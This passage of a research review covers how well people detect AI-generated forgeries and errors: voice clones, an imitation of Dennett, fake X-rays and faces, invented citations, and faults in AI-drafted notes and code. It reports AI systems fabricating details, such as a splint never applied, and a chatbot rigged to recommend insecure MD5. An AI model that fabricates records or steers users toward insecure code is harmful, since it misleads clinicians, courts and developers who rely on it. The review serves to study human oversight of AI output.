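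Wenger and colleagues saw the same thing in video interviews with 14 computer science students. Everyone kept their cameras off, and one of the two interviewers spoke only through a voice clone. Half of the students knew that interviewer's voice at least slightly. All 14 answered the cloned voice's questions, opened a website on request and gave their student numbers. Ten had heard beforehand that the interviewer was ill, and seven of those later said this had settled any doubts. The other four all admitted afterwards that something had seemed off, but none had spoken up, which one student said would have been quite an insult.

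### Imitating a philosopher

Readers can compare the claims in a piece of imitated writing with what the imitated author believes, which they can't do with a forged photograph or voice. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) tested this in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, using the work of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher known for his writing on consciousness and free will. In March 2022 they fine-tuned GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, by training it further on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles so that its output would resemble his writing.

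Dennett wrote short answers to ten philosophical questions. The researchers collected four answers to each question from the model. They discarded some answers for length and two for other reasons, but none for quality. They trimmed the rest to about the length of Dennett's and made the punctuation uniform. Readers then saw all five answers to a question and picked the one they thought was his.

The 25 experts on Dennett, most of whom had read over a thousand pages of his work, picked his real answer from five choices 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected at least 80%. On the usual signal detection model, 51% corresponds to a d′ of about 1, and 80% to about 2. If the experts had seen the answers one at a time, half of them genuine, a d′ of 1 would have let them judge about 69% correctly at best. In the actual test, they knew that exactly one answer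 was real, an advantage that a reviewer with a single suspicious letter doesn't have.

The other readers' scores make it hard to tell how much the experts' knowledge of Dennett helped them. A group of 302 philosophy blog readers scored 48%, not statistically different from the experts' score, though only 18% of the group had read at least a thousand pages of Dennett. Another 98 people from an online research pool, most of whom had never taken a philosophy class, scored 24%, close to guessing. Much of the blog readers' advantage over this second group could therefore come from subject expertise, and deeper reading of Dennett added little that the test could detect.

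Experts did best when Dennett's answers contained personal clues. They were right 80% of the time on a question about the philosopher David Chalmers and 76% on one about Jerry Fodor, partly because Dennett called them "Dave" and "Jerry" while the model mostly used their surnames. Experts also recognised bad imitations, and nine of the 40 machine answers fooled none of them. One of the two answers they rated least like Dennett's described consciousness as "one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe". Online participants found that answer quite like something a philosopher might say.

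But knowing an author's usual views can lead experts to reject his real answer. Asked whether a robot could ever have beliefs, Dennett replied that today's smart machines have none, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Five of the 25 experts chose this answer, while eleven chose a machine's answer that some existing robots have beliefs, which was closer to Dennett's early work. Dennett later told the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence, because he did think chess computers had beliefs of a limited kind. On free will, too, more experts chose a machine's summary of a standard position than Dennett's joke about having to institutionalise the questioner.

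The experts were, in effect, comparing each answer with what Dennett would typically say. A model trained on everything Dennett wrote is good at producing typical answers, while a person answering questions on a given afternoon may give less typical ones. The model was weak on facts. One machine answer described Dennett's book *Freedom Evolves* as due out the next year, though it had come out in 2003, and only one expert chose that answer.

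GPT-3 was far weaker than current models, and the answers were little more than a paragraph long, which gives an imitator few chances to make a mistake. The experiment shows that by early 2022 a machine could already fool Dennett scholars about half the time under these conditions, but not how the scholars would do against a 2026 model or with essay-length answers.

### How photographs, voices and writing compare

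The three media can't be fairly ranked by these scores because the tests used different tasks and generators of different ages, and a better voice clone could reverse the order. The d′ of 2.5 for famous voices comes from a 2021 study in which listeners compared two clips, while the 0.25 for famous faces comes from a test that used a newer generator and showed pictures one at a time.

The kind of mistake that familiarity brings differs more clearly between photographs, voices and writing. Familiarity made viewers more likely to accept both real and fake photographs, but it made listeners more doubtful of both real and fake recordings of Trump and Obama. In writing, it led experts to prefer a typical imitation to an untypical original. So a manager who chooses a reviewer for knowing the source well can't predict from that alone whether the reviewer will miss forgeries or reject genuine work,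 and would have to test for both.

The successes have more in common, because in each case the reader knew a particular fact about the source that the generator had not reproduced. Dennett's experts did well when they noticed that he would have written "Dave", and Chris Rudge caught the invented book attributed to Crawford because its title lay outside her field. Text gives people many chances to use such knowledge, and so does a phone call, because the caller has to say something. A cropped photograph of a face gives them hardly any, because it mainly shows what the person looks like, and a generator given enough pictures of the person will get that right.

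### What a reference sample adds to memory

Reviewers who don't know the source can often find genuine material to compare with the suspicious item, and those who do know it can do the same rather than rely on memory. Kramer and colleagues' third experiment tested how much this helps. They showed 127 new viewers the same celebrity pictures, each between two other photographs of the same person, both labelled "real photograph". Detection of fakes rose from 32% to 56%. Acceptance of real photographs fell from 70% to 62%, so greater suspicion explains only part of the gain. Across the whole group, d′ (the ability to tell fakes from real photographs) rose from 0.10 to 0.46, and c (the bias towards answering "real") fell from 0.49 to 0.10.

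The next table compares the two experiments at the lowest and highest levels of familiarity. The d′ and c values are again rough calculations from the researchers' estimates. The last column is based on the assumptions that 10% of pictures are fake before review and that viewers would perform as they did in the experiments, where half the pictures were fake.

| Viewers | Fakes caught | Real photographs doubted | d′ | c | Fakes among accepted pictures |
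|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only, least familiar | 34% | 41% | −0.2 | 0.3 | 11% |
| Memory only, most familiar | 29% | 21% | 0.25 | 0.7 | 9% |
| Labelled photographs, least familiar | 55% | 45% | 0.25 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Labelled photographs, most familiar | 57% | 31% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 6% |

Viewers who barely knew a face but had two labelled photographs were about as good at telling real from fake as viewers who knew it well and had none, and the group with photographs caught nearly twice as many of the fakes. The benefits of familiarity and reference photographs also seem to add together, since the photographs improved d′ by roughly 0.4 at both ends of the familiarity scale. If the photographs worked only by showing what the celebrity looks like, they should have helped the viewers who knew the face least the most. Perhaps they also showed what a real photograph of that person looks like,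 including details of skin and lighting that even a fan doesn't remember. This explanation is a guess, and the uncertainty around each estimate is wide.

Even with the best of these reviewers, 6% of the accepted pictures would have been fake, down from 10%, and almost a third of the genuine ones would have been doubted. The labels also have to be trustworthy. In the fourth experiment, 120 viewers saw the same sets of three pictures without labels and had to say which one was fake or that all were real. When there was a fake, they picked it out 33% of the time. The estimate from the researchers' model was 26%, which they treat as chance because there were four possible answers.

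The viewers did slightly better than that suggests. They wrongly picked a picture in half of the sets that contained no fake. Picking at random that often would find about 17% of the fakes, and the viewers found more. Familiarity raised their success from 22% to 31% when a fake was present. The paper's figures for sets without a fake conflict. Its odds ratio shows no effect of familiarity, but its predicted accuracy rises from 44% to 55%. Even with familiarity, viewers missed most of the fakes. If any of three pictures from an internet search might be fake, comparing them with each other is a weak check.

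A reference sample can also lead a reviewer to check whether two voices match instead of whether one is artificial. In a second test by Barrington and colleagues, 304 people heard two clips and said whether the speakers were the same person, without being warned that some voices were artificial. They rarely confused two real people with similar voices, but they judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time. A sample of the manager's real voice would help an employee catch a colleague doing an impression, but far less often a clone, which is made to match that voice. Kramer and colleagues' viewers had the same kind of side-by-side evidence but used it to decide whether a machine had made the picture.

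A short sample does little to make a stranger's voice familiar. Wenger and colleagues let listeners hear some speakers for 30 seconds to two minutes before the test. The listeners still rejected only 50% of those speakers' clones, the same as for complete strangers, and they accepted only 70% of the genuine pairs, compared with 91% for complete strangers.

For writing, the Dennett experiment measured only memory, because the researchers told readers not to look anything up. In a library, any of them could have found the publication date of *Freedom Evolves*, but checking there would also have made Dennett's real answer about robots look more suspicious. Published work is a good reference for checking dates, titles and quotations, but a poorer one for judging whether an author would say something new.

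The best reference to check against is one the forger has not been able to copy. The participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* saw no immediate defence against cloned voices of relatives except a code word agreed within the family. A listener can use a code word without hearing anything wrong with the voice, but has to ask for it, which the students on the video call would have found rude.

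## Choosing reviewers who know the subject: forged X-rays and wrong answers

Most reviewers have never met the person whose work or likeness they are checking. Hospitals, courts and journals choose them for their subject expertise, so a radiologist reads the scan and a lawyer reads the brief. Radiologists are a good test of this approach because they spend their careers examining medical images, and researchers have shown them many fakes.

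### Radiologists and forged X-rays

The best-known experiment, by Mickael Tordjman and colleagues, appeared in the journal *Radiology* in March 2026. According to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, which owns the journal, 17 radiologists from six countries with 0 to 40 years of experience examined 264 X-rays, half of them fake.

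The study had three stages, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. In the first, the radiologists didn't know what the study was about. They rated the quality of 154 X-rays of various parts of the body, 77 of them made with ChatGPT, and gave a diagnosis for each. The researchers then asked the radiologists whether they had noticed anything unusual. In the second stage, the radiologists learned that some images were fake and had to say which. In the third, they did the same with 110 chest X-rays, half of them made with RoentGen, which Stanford researchers built to generate such images.

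The most quoted result is that 41% of the radiologists, seven of 17, noticed the fakes without a warning. The abstract and Hall (2026), in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, both report the figure this way, but the RSNA release's wording, "only 41% spontaneously identified AI-generated images", could easily be read as a share of images. The other ten radiologists examined 77 fakes and didn't report that anything was artificial. The seven who noticed may have recognised dozens of fakes or only one or two, so the 41% doesn't measure the share of fakes caught.

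Once warned, the radiologists judged 75% of the first set correctly, with individual scores from 58% to 92%, and 70% of the chest X-rays. Hall quotes Tordjman as saying that one in five fakes went undetected. If that refers to the first set, where half the images were fake, the radiologists must also have wrongly called about 30% of the genuine X-rays fake. That gives a d′ of about 1.4 and a criterion of about −0.2, which means they were slightly biased towards calling images fake.

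The radiologists were much better at diagnosis. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* puts diagnostic accuracy at about 92% for real and fake images alike. A doctor who sees a fracture in a fake X-ray has still read it correctly, because the image does show a fracture. Skill at diagnosis may even make radiologists more likely to accept fakes. They learn to recognise the same fracture in images from different machines and at different exposures, which means ignoring the sort of detail that might reveal a fake.

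Years of experience didn't correlate with accuracy. With only 17 people, though, a correlation would have had to reach nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Musculoskeletal radiologists, who specialise in bones and joints, did significantly better than other specialists. According to Hall, the clue the radiologists mentioned most often was bone that looked too smooth, which fits this result because people who look at bones all day should have a clearer idea of how rough they ought to be.

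A larger study gives better evidence on whether experience helps. Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams of the University of Edinburgh published *Real or not real?* in *Clinical Radiology* in July 2026. They showed 182 radiologists 20 fake scans and 10 real ones. The radiologists caught 75% of the fakes and accepted 83.4% of the real scans, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*. That is a d′ of about 1.6, with almost no bias. Again, years of experience made no difference. Radiologists whose specialty matched the image were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the rest. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to one extra correct answer in about 26 images.

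These were also fairly easy fakes. The researchers made them by adapting Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older general-purpose generator, with only 20 to 30 reference images for each type of scan, according to EMJ's *AI Images Challenge Radiology Detection Skills*. Even so, the most convincing fake, a head CT, fooled 76% of the radiologists. Neither study tested people without medical training, so we can't tell from them how much better radiologists are than other people at spotting fake scans.

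### Newer fakes, and a real image beside them

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, used two much newer generators, one from OpenAI and one from Google. They took 320 real X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs or pneumonia, and turned the findings in each X-ray's report into a prompt. Each generator then made two fakes per patient, one from the prompt alone and the other from the prompt and a real X-ray of a healthy person of the same sex and similar age, to which it had to add the disease.

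Four radiologists judged all 1,600 images one at a time, without knowing that 80% were fake. They caught 45% of the fakes and mistook 7.6% of the real X-rays for fakes. Overall, they were right 55% of the time, whereas calling every image fake would have scored 80%.

The table casts doubt on the idea that the newer generators nearly halved radiologists' ability to spot a fake. It also includes a small test from *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, in which two experienced neuroradiologists each looked at 75 real and 75 synthetic MRI images. The d′ and c values are rough because they come from pooled percentages.

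| Reviewers and images | Fakes caught | Real images rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 radiologists, ChatGPT X-rays | about 80% | about 30% | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| 182 radiologists, scans of several kinds | 75% | 17% | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 radiologists, chest X-rays from newer generators | 45% | 8% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 2 neuroradiologists, synthetic MRI | 19% | 17% | 0.05 | 0.9 |

The radiologists in Wang and colleagues' study could tell fake images from real ones about as well as those in Tordjman's study, but were far more reluctant to call an image fake. A hospital could therefore catch more fakes by making radiologists like Wang's more suspicious. This wouldn't help with the neuroradiologists, who flagged real and synthetic images about equally often.

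The type of fake did affect sensitivity. The four radiologists caught 56% of the fakes made from text alone but only 34% of those built on a real X-ray, which lowers d′ from about 1.6 to 1.0. A generator that starts from a real X-ray can keep the ribs, exposure and grain, and only has to invent the disease. This kind of fake would also be the most convenient for a fraudster, who could turn their own healthy X-ray into evidence for an insurance claim. Gastroenterologists in *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* recognised nearly every fake from one older kind of generator, but mistook more than three-quarters of those from a newer kind for real images or altered copies of real ones. Their level of experience made little difference.

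Wang and colleagues then retested each radiologist on the missed fakes that were based on a real X-ray. They showed each fake beside the real X-ray of the patient whose report had supplied the prompt, and asked which of the two was fake. The radiologists now identified 79% of the missed fakes from OpenAI's generator and 84% of those from Google's. Guessing would have given 50%. The evidence of forgery had been visible the first time, but the radiologists hadn't recognised it without a real image to compare.

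The results on these pairs are also the only hint in the X-ray studies that experience matters. With OpenAI's fakes, the radiologist with 20 years' experience chose correctly 98% of the time, the one with 16 years 92%, the one with 13 years 72% and the one with four years 61%. With Google's fakes, the order was the same except that the radiologist with four years' experience did better than the one with 13. Four people are too few to establish a pattern, especially against 182 who showed none, but experience may help people more when they can compare two images than when they judge one alone. In ordinary work, a radiologist who suspects an X-ray is fake would rarely have a matching genuine one, except perhaps an earlier X-ray of the same patient.

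### Planted errors in an AI's ratings

Subject experts should be better at catching wrong content than forgeries, because they know the subject. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested this with an AI system that watches teaching videos and scores them from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, use of examples and pace. The 12 reviewers all had at least an undergraduate degree and some teaching experience. Each first scored 12 videos without help, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and rated how much they agreed. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by two points or more. They told the reviewers that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with it.

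If a clear disagreement counts as a flag, the reviewers caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the AI's sound scores. This gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7, close to the results for Wang and colleagues' radiologists. The reviewers could tell sound scores from wrong ones to some extent, but they leaned toward accepting the AI's scores.

The size of the error made a large difference. The reviewers caught 29% of errors of two points, 41% of errors of three and 55% of errors of four. Four points is the biggest error possible on this scale, because it turns the worst score into the best or the best into the worst, and the reviewers still failed to object nearly half the time. (A neutral answer counted as a miss, so they didn't actively approve all of these.)

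They were slow to object partly because they disagreed among themselves. When they scored the videos alone, each person's score for a given quality of a video typically differed from the average by about one point. Someone who thinks a video deserves a 3 for pace, and knows that a colleague might reasonably give it a 4, has little reason to object when the AI gives it a 5.

We can learn little about the value of subject knowledge from the planted errors, because the researchers had removed any that a reviewer couldn't check from the video itself. But one of the videos contained a real error that took subject knowledge to catch. The narrator of a video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, said that DNA is copied during the first stage of division, when the cell actually copies it before division starts. The AI noticed the mistake, but all 12 reviewers had accepted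 the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The reviewers were experienced teachers, but most were probably not biologists, since everyone had to rate videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science.

Dong and colleagues also found that reviewers rarely changed their own scores, even after recognising that the AI was wrong. They revised 21% of their scores after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a sound AI score. A reviewer who rejects the AI's score has no reason to change their own. Because reviewers had scored the videos before seeing the AI's scores, the errors they missed did little damage. By the reported percentages, only about 11 of 312 scores moved towards a planted error. In a system that keeps the AI's score unless somebody objects, more than half of the planted errors would have stood.

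### Inventions and omissions in medical notes

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) asked six emergency physicians at a Seoul hospital to write discharge notes, which record what happened to a patient and what should happen next, for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, the physicians edited an AI system's drafts for the same cases. Editing a draft took a median of 32 seconds per note, compared with 69.5 seconds for writing one by hand.

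An audit of the 50 drafts found one fabrication, in which the AI recorded that staff had applied a splint and a dressing when nobody had. Five of the six physicians removed this from their notes, and the one who left it in was the least experienced.

That is encouraging, but the test involved only six physicians and one error. Even if those six judgments were a fair sample, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%. The one physician who missed the error was the least experienced, but that would happen by chance one time in six. The physicians had also written up the same patient by hand earlier that day, which should have helped them notice a splint that wasn't in the records. A busy doctor signing a draft about a colleague's patient wouldn't have that help.

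The audit also found six drafts that left something out. To judge how serious this was, the researchers looked at 36 notes that physicians had written by hand for the same cases. In 21 of them, the physician had omitted the same item. Song and colleagues conclude that the missing items were probably not critical to safety. That may be right, but doctors who leave something out of their own notes are also unlikely to notice when an AI system does the same. The researchers checked whether the physicians removed the invention, but not whether they restored the missing items.

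Other evidence suggests the physicians didn't add much. Three senior emergency doctors, who didn't know which notes had been edited, rated the edited notes slightly lower than the untouched drafts for completeness (4.23 against 4.34 out of 5) and correctness (4.38 against 4.45). The editing made the notes more concise, but some of what the physicians cut may have been worth keeping.

Omissions are harder to notice than inventions because nothing in the draft prompts the reviewer to check. If a note mentions a splint the patient never had, a doctor reading it can question that sentence and look in the record. To notice a missing allergy, the doctor has to know already what belongs in the note, from having treated the patient or from a checklist, or has to read the whole record and compare. Checking a ten-sentence draft for inventions takes at most ten look-ups, while checking it for omissions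 can take as long as writing it. To someone who reads only the draft, a note with something missing looks the same as a short, complete one, so in signal detection terms their d′ for omissions is close to zero, however much medicine they know.

A reviewer who knows the particular case can identify what an AI answer leaves out. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists check AI answers to questions about their own papers. One answer described how engineers tested an array of microphones before using it. The scientist who wrote the paper called the answer accurate but incomplete, because it left out the main early test, from which the engineers had learned most of their lessons. The scientist also noted a problem with the order of events. A developer of the AI system, who checked the same answer, saw that important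 information was missing but couldn't say what it was, and didn't notice the problem with the order.

Ten more scientists reviewed answers about their own papers. They readily spotted factual mistakes and gaps but missed some subtle fabrications and faulty citations, which a list of 20 kinds of error seemed to help them find. This evidence comes from observation and interviews, so it can't show how much a checklist raises the catch rate, but it suggests that people who know a subject well can still forget to check parts of an answer.

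### Peer reviewers, lawyers and invented references

Scientific journals relied on experts to find errors long before AI systems wrote papers. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter et al., 2008) describes an experiment with 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The researchers inserted nine major errors into each of three papers. In the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors (29%), and training made only a small difference afterwards. They most often noticed a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, a textbook fault in a medical trial.

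Modern papers have more places where reviewers can miss an error. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. One AI reviewer reported a fault in a paper's code that, if real, would make its core data wrong. "Human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out," the scientist assessing it commented. Another scientist thought an AI reviewer was probably right about some code but said they hadn't read all of it. Human reviewers may well have had the knowledge to recognise the fault, but they would have missed it because they don't usually check the code.

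Peer reviewers who know their field also miss many invented references. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2025, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that an AI system had probably invented. Any of the reviewers could have searched for a title in seconds. The estimate doesn't give a catch rate, since it leaves out any papers that reviewers rejected or corrected because of invented references.

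Lawyers and judges have missed invented court cases too. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a judge in the US state of Georgia refused a woman's request to reopen her divorce, in an order that relied on two cases that didn't exist. Her husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order. The woman pointed out the invented cases on appeal, and the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. The court suspected that the lawyer had used generative AI but could not be sure.

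Legal training may make such a citation more believable, because it has the right form and supports a point of law that sounds familiar. No judge knows every case as well as Chris Rudge knew Lisa Burton Crawford's work, but every judge can look up the real ones in a database. In this case, someone only had to look up the citation, which required almost no expertise, and the woman whose divorce was at stake had the strongest reason to do it.

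### Programmers and code they haven't written

Programming allows the cleanest comparison between general expertise and knowledge of the specific item, because the same person can review code they wrote, code an AI system wrote for them and code they have never seen. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested 35 students, academics and professional developers on three small Java tasks, such as calculating an invoice. Each participant wrote one program alone and another with an AI chatbot. For the third, they only read a description of what the program should do.

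The researchers then planted faults in all three programs and asked the participants to find them. The faults, such as a number that is off by one or a minus sign in place of a plus, didn't stop the programs from running. Participants hadn't known about this test in advance, so they had no reason to memorise their code. They found 88.5% of the faults in code they had written, 80% in code they had produced with the chatbot and 66.9% in code they hadn't seen before.

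The unseen programs came from a public software library or an AI model, so the last figure is the closest to what happens when a programmer reviews AI-written code that somebody else requested. But it overstates how well programmers do in ordinary work. Participants missed a third even though the programs were short, they knew the programs contained faults, and they had a description to check them against. A programmer who presses Tab to accept a suggestion in Cursor is usually not looking for faults.

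People who asked a chatbot for code got some of the benefit of writing it themselves, but participants who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood their code significantly less well. Participants were also tested soon after programming, and the advantage of having produced the code would presumably shrink as they forgot the details.

A reviewer who didn't write the code can at least find out what it was supposed to do. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. Some parts were labelled as written by an AI tool and shown with the prompt, though people had written all of the code. The practitioners looked longer at the labelled parts but didn't scan them more thoroughly. Fourteen of them used the prompt in their review, as background or as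 a requirement the code had to meet. The researchers didn't score how many faults anyone found, so we don't know whether the prompt helped. But without a statement of what the code should do, a reviewer can only judge whether it does something sensible, and would pass a program that calculates a different discount from the one intended.

Some faults can't be found even by comparing the output with the request. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Serafini and colleagues gave 76 developers a version of ChatGPT rigged to recommend MD5, an outdated and insecure algorithm. Warnings didn't stop the developers from relying too much on the chatbot. Code that uses MD5 runs normally and does what the developer asked for. To object, a developer has to know that security specialists abandoned MD5 years ago, and a skilled programmer may not know that.

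### What to look for in an expert

Years of experience are the easiest qualification to verify, but they did not predict performance in the two larger X-ray studies. A matching specialty added about four percentage points among Cronshaw and Williams's radiologists. Having written the code added nearly 22 points compared with reading it for the first time. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that an organisation should ask what a reviewer knows about the particular item before asking how senior they are.

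Knowing the item helps because it gives the reviewer a precise expectation. The microphone paper's author knew which test should have come first, so a small deviation stood out. EduPanel's reviewers had only a rough idea of what score a video deserved, and a two-point error was usually too small for them to challenge. Broad expertise is often enough to catch a gross error, such as a dose a hundred times too high, but a dose that is wrong by a third may look fine to any doctor who doesn't know the patient's weight.

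When nobody knows the item, a reviewer can check it against an outside standard instead. Wang and colleagues' radiologists had the real X-ray for this, and the judge in Georgia could have used a database of cases. The reviewer still has to consult the standard and be expert enough to understand the comparison. The best reviewer for an AI-drafted discharge note is therefore probably the doctor who treated the patient, with the record open, even if a more senior colleague is free. None of these studies has tested that choice directly. One physician left the invented splint in the note, which is a reason to test it.

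## Choosing or training reviewers who know the generator's habits

A reviewer who knows neither the supposed author nor the subject may still know how AI systems tend to write. Someone who edits chatbot text all day can judge whether an answer sounds like a chatbot, rather than whether it sounds like Dennett, as the Dennett scholars did. A few people are extremely good at recognizing chatbot text. Researchers have also tried to teach a similar skill for images in half an hour or less, with much weaker results.

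### Frequent chatbot users as detectors

For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork. Five often used chatbots for writing work such as editing and copywriting. The other four didn't use chatbots, or used them only for other things. All nine read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, said whether a person or an AI system had written each one, and explained why in a paragraph. The human articles came from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. The researchers had an AI model write a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle, so that readers couldn't use the topic to tell human and AI articles apart.

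All nine people read the first 60 articles, half of them by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The five frequent users caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones, a d′ of about 3.3. The four inexperienced readers caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged 52.5%, a d′ of about 0.1, which is close to guessing. (A table in the paper gives false-alarm rates of 4.0% and 51.7%, which would barely change either d′.) The inexperienced readers still rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average, not far below the frequent users' 4.39.

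Nine people is a small sample, but the way the researchers found the frequent users makes the result more convincing. They started with five readers, noticed that the one who edited AI text every day was nearly perfect, and recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. All four did well too. The frequent users also edit and write copy, so some of their advantage may come from being careful readers in general.

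The five frequent users then read four more batches of 60 articles, bringing their total to 300. The figures below are averages of their individual scores, with rough values of d′ and c.

| AI articles written by | Caught | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 3% | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 2.8 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 95% | 4% | 3.4 | 0.1 |
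| o1-pro | 79% | 3% | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| o1-pro, told to seem human | 74% | 7% | 2.1 | 0.4 |

Paraphrasing did not hide the AI's typical words from the readers, who mentioned them in 88% of their correct explanations for paraphrased articles and 70% for the originals.

For the last batch, the researchers paid each reader $45 for a list of the clues they used and compiled the lists into a guidebook. They then told o1-pro, a new OpenAI reasoning model at the time, to write articles that would fool someone using the guidebook. Four of the five readers still caught an average of 92.5% of the AI articles. Nearly all of the decline in the table comes from the fifth reader, who had caught 87%, 100% and 93% in the first three batches but caught 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of the disguised ones. A majority vote of the five readers was wrong about one of the 300 articles.

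### What they noticed

The explanations mentioned vocabulary most often (53%), such as "crucial" and "testament", followed by sentence structure (36%), such as a habit of listing exactly three things. About a quarter mentioned grammar, usually because the AI articles were too correct. Some clues took more thought, as when one reader complained that every expert in an article spoke the same way and that the quotations sounded like the text around them.

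The inexperienced readers often read the signs backwards. They expected people to write more grammatically than machines and took any fancy word as a sign of AI. They also attributed neutral prose to AI, which caused many false alarms because news articles are supposed to be neutral.

The frequent users relied on different clues, which helps explain why their majority vote was so good. Only one noticed that AI articles kept using the same names, although about two-thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude included an Emily or a Sarah. The reader who failed on o1-pro's articles had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both.

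Larger studies of ordinary readers have found much less ability. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, asked 214 people to judge 500 texts, and they were right about 59% of the time. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, found that 1,054 people couldn't tell news written by any of six language models from news written by people. But the 19 readers in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026) averaged 87.6% across nine languages. Differences between the readers could explain these results, but so could differences between the texts.

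Practice at the test itself seems to help very little. Kalashnikova and colleagues measured an improvement of 0.1–0.2%. People who edit chatbot text for a living may learn its habits because they always know that a machine wrote it, but none of these studies tested that explanation.

### Five minutes of training on AI-made faces

*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested 664 people, including 283 super-recognisers. Super-recognisers are exceptionally good at recognising faces, and those in this study had scored far above average on at least three face tests. The fakes were portraits of non-existent people generated by StyleGAN3. In the first experiment, viewers saw one face at a time and had up to ten seconds to say whether it was real.

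Some viewers took a five-minute training session before the test, and a separate group took the test without training. In the session, viewers saw six fakes with visible faults, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and then practiced on ten faces with feedback.

| Viewers | Fakes caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |
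| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 |

Trained ordinary viewers caught 20 percentage points more of the fakes than untrained ones, but their d′ was near zero, so they were still guessing. By a rough calculation, they also called about half of the real faces fake. Untrained viewers judged the fakes to be real more often than they did the real photographs, and training corrected this illusion. One explanation for the illusion is that these generators produce rather average faces, which people find familiar and therefore believable.

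After training, the super-recognisers could tell real faces from fake ones, though less well than the radiologists in the studies of forged X-rays, so exceptional skill with real faces carries over only partly to synthetic ones. Training improved both groups by a similar amount, so Gray and colleagues suspect that super-recognisers' natural advantage comes from something other than spotting rendering faults.

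In a second experiment, viewers saw a real face beside a fake one and had to pick the fake. Trained super-recognisers were right 64% of the time and trained ordinary viewers 48%, compared with 50% for guessing. Seeing a real photograph of somebody else helped them little, whereas labelled photographs of the same celebrity did help viewers in Kramer and colleagues' experiment.

### Training that works better, and training that fails

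Other researchers teach people to attend to overall impressions instead of faults, as Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) did with 45 people in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*. According to the Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones, and untrained people mistake these qualities for signs of a real person. All 45 participants improved, and their average accuracy nearly doubled.

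A 15-to-20-minute British training programme called DISCERN-AI also uses overall impressions. The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) reports that the training raised people's performance from below chance to above it, and that they caught more of the fakes and raised fewer false alarms. Computer models using the same cues were 94% accurate, better than the trainees.

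Many short trainings achieve less. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five of them on 1,200 Americans, using varied scenes as well as portraits. Written tips with example pictures worked best, raising the share of fakes caught from 61% to 74%. The same tips without pictures raised it to 69%. A game and ten practice images with feedback had no significant effect. Neither did an explanation of how image generators work, so understanding a generator in principle evidently doesn't replace knowing what its pictures look like.

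Even the best of the five mostly made people more suspicious. The share of real images that people accepted fell from 84% to 80%, though a drop that small could be chance. If the averages are accurate, people's ability to tell real from fake (d′) rose only from about 1.3 to 1.5, while their bias towards answering "real" (c) fell from 0.35 to 0.1. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* reports a similar problem in a test of 184 people. The trained group was only 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the untrained one, and training seemed to make people worse at recognising real faces.

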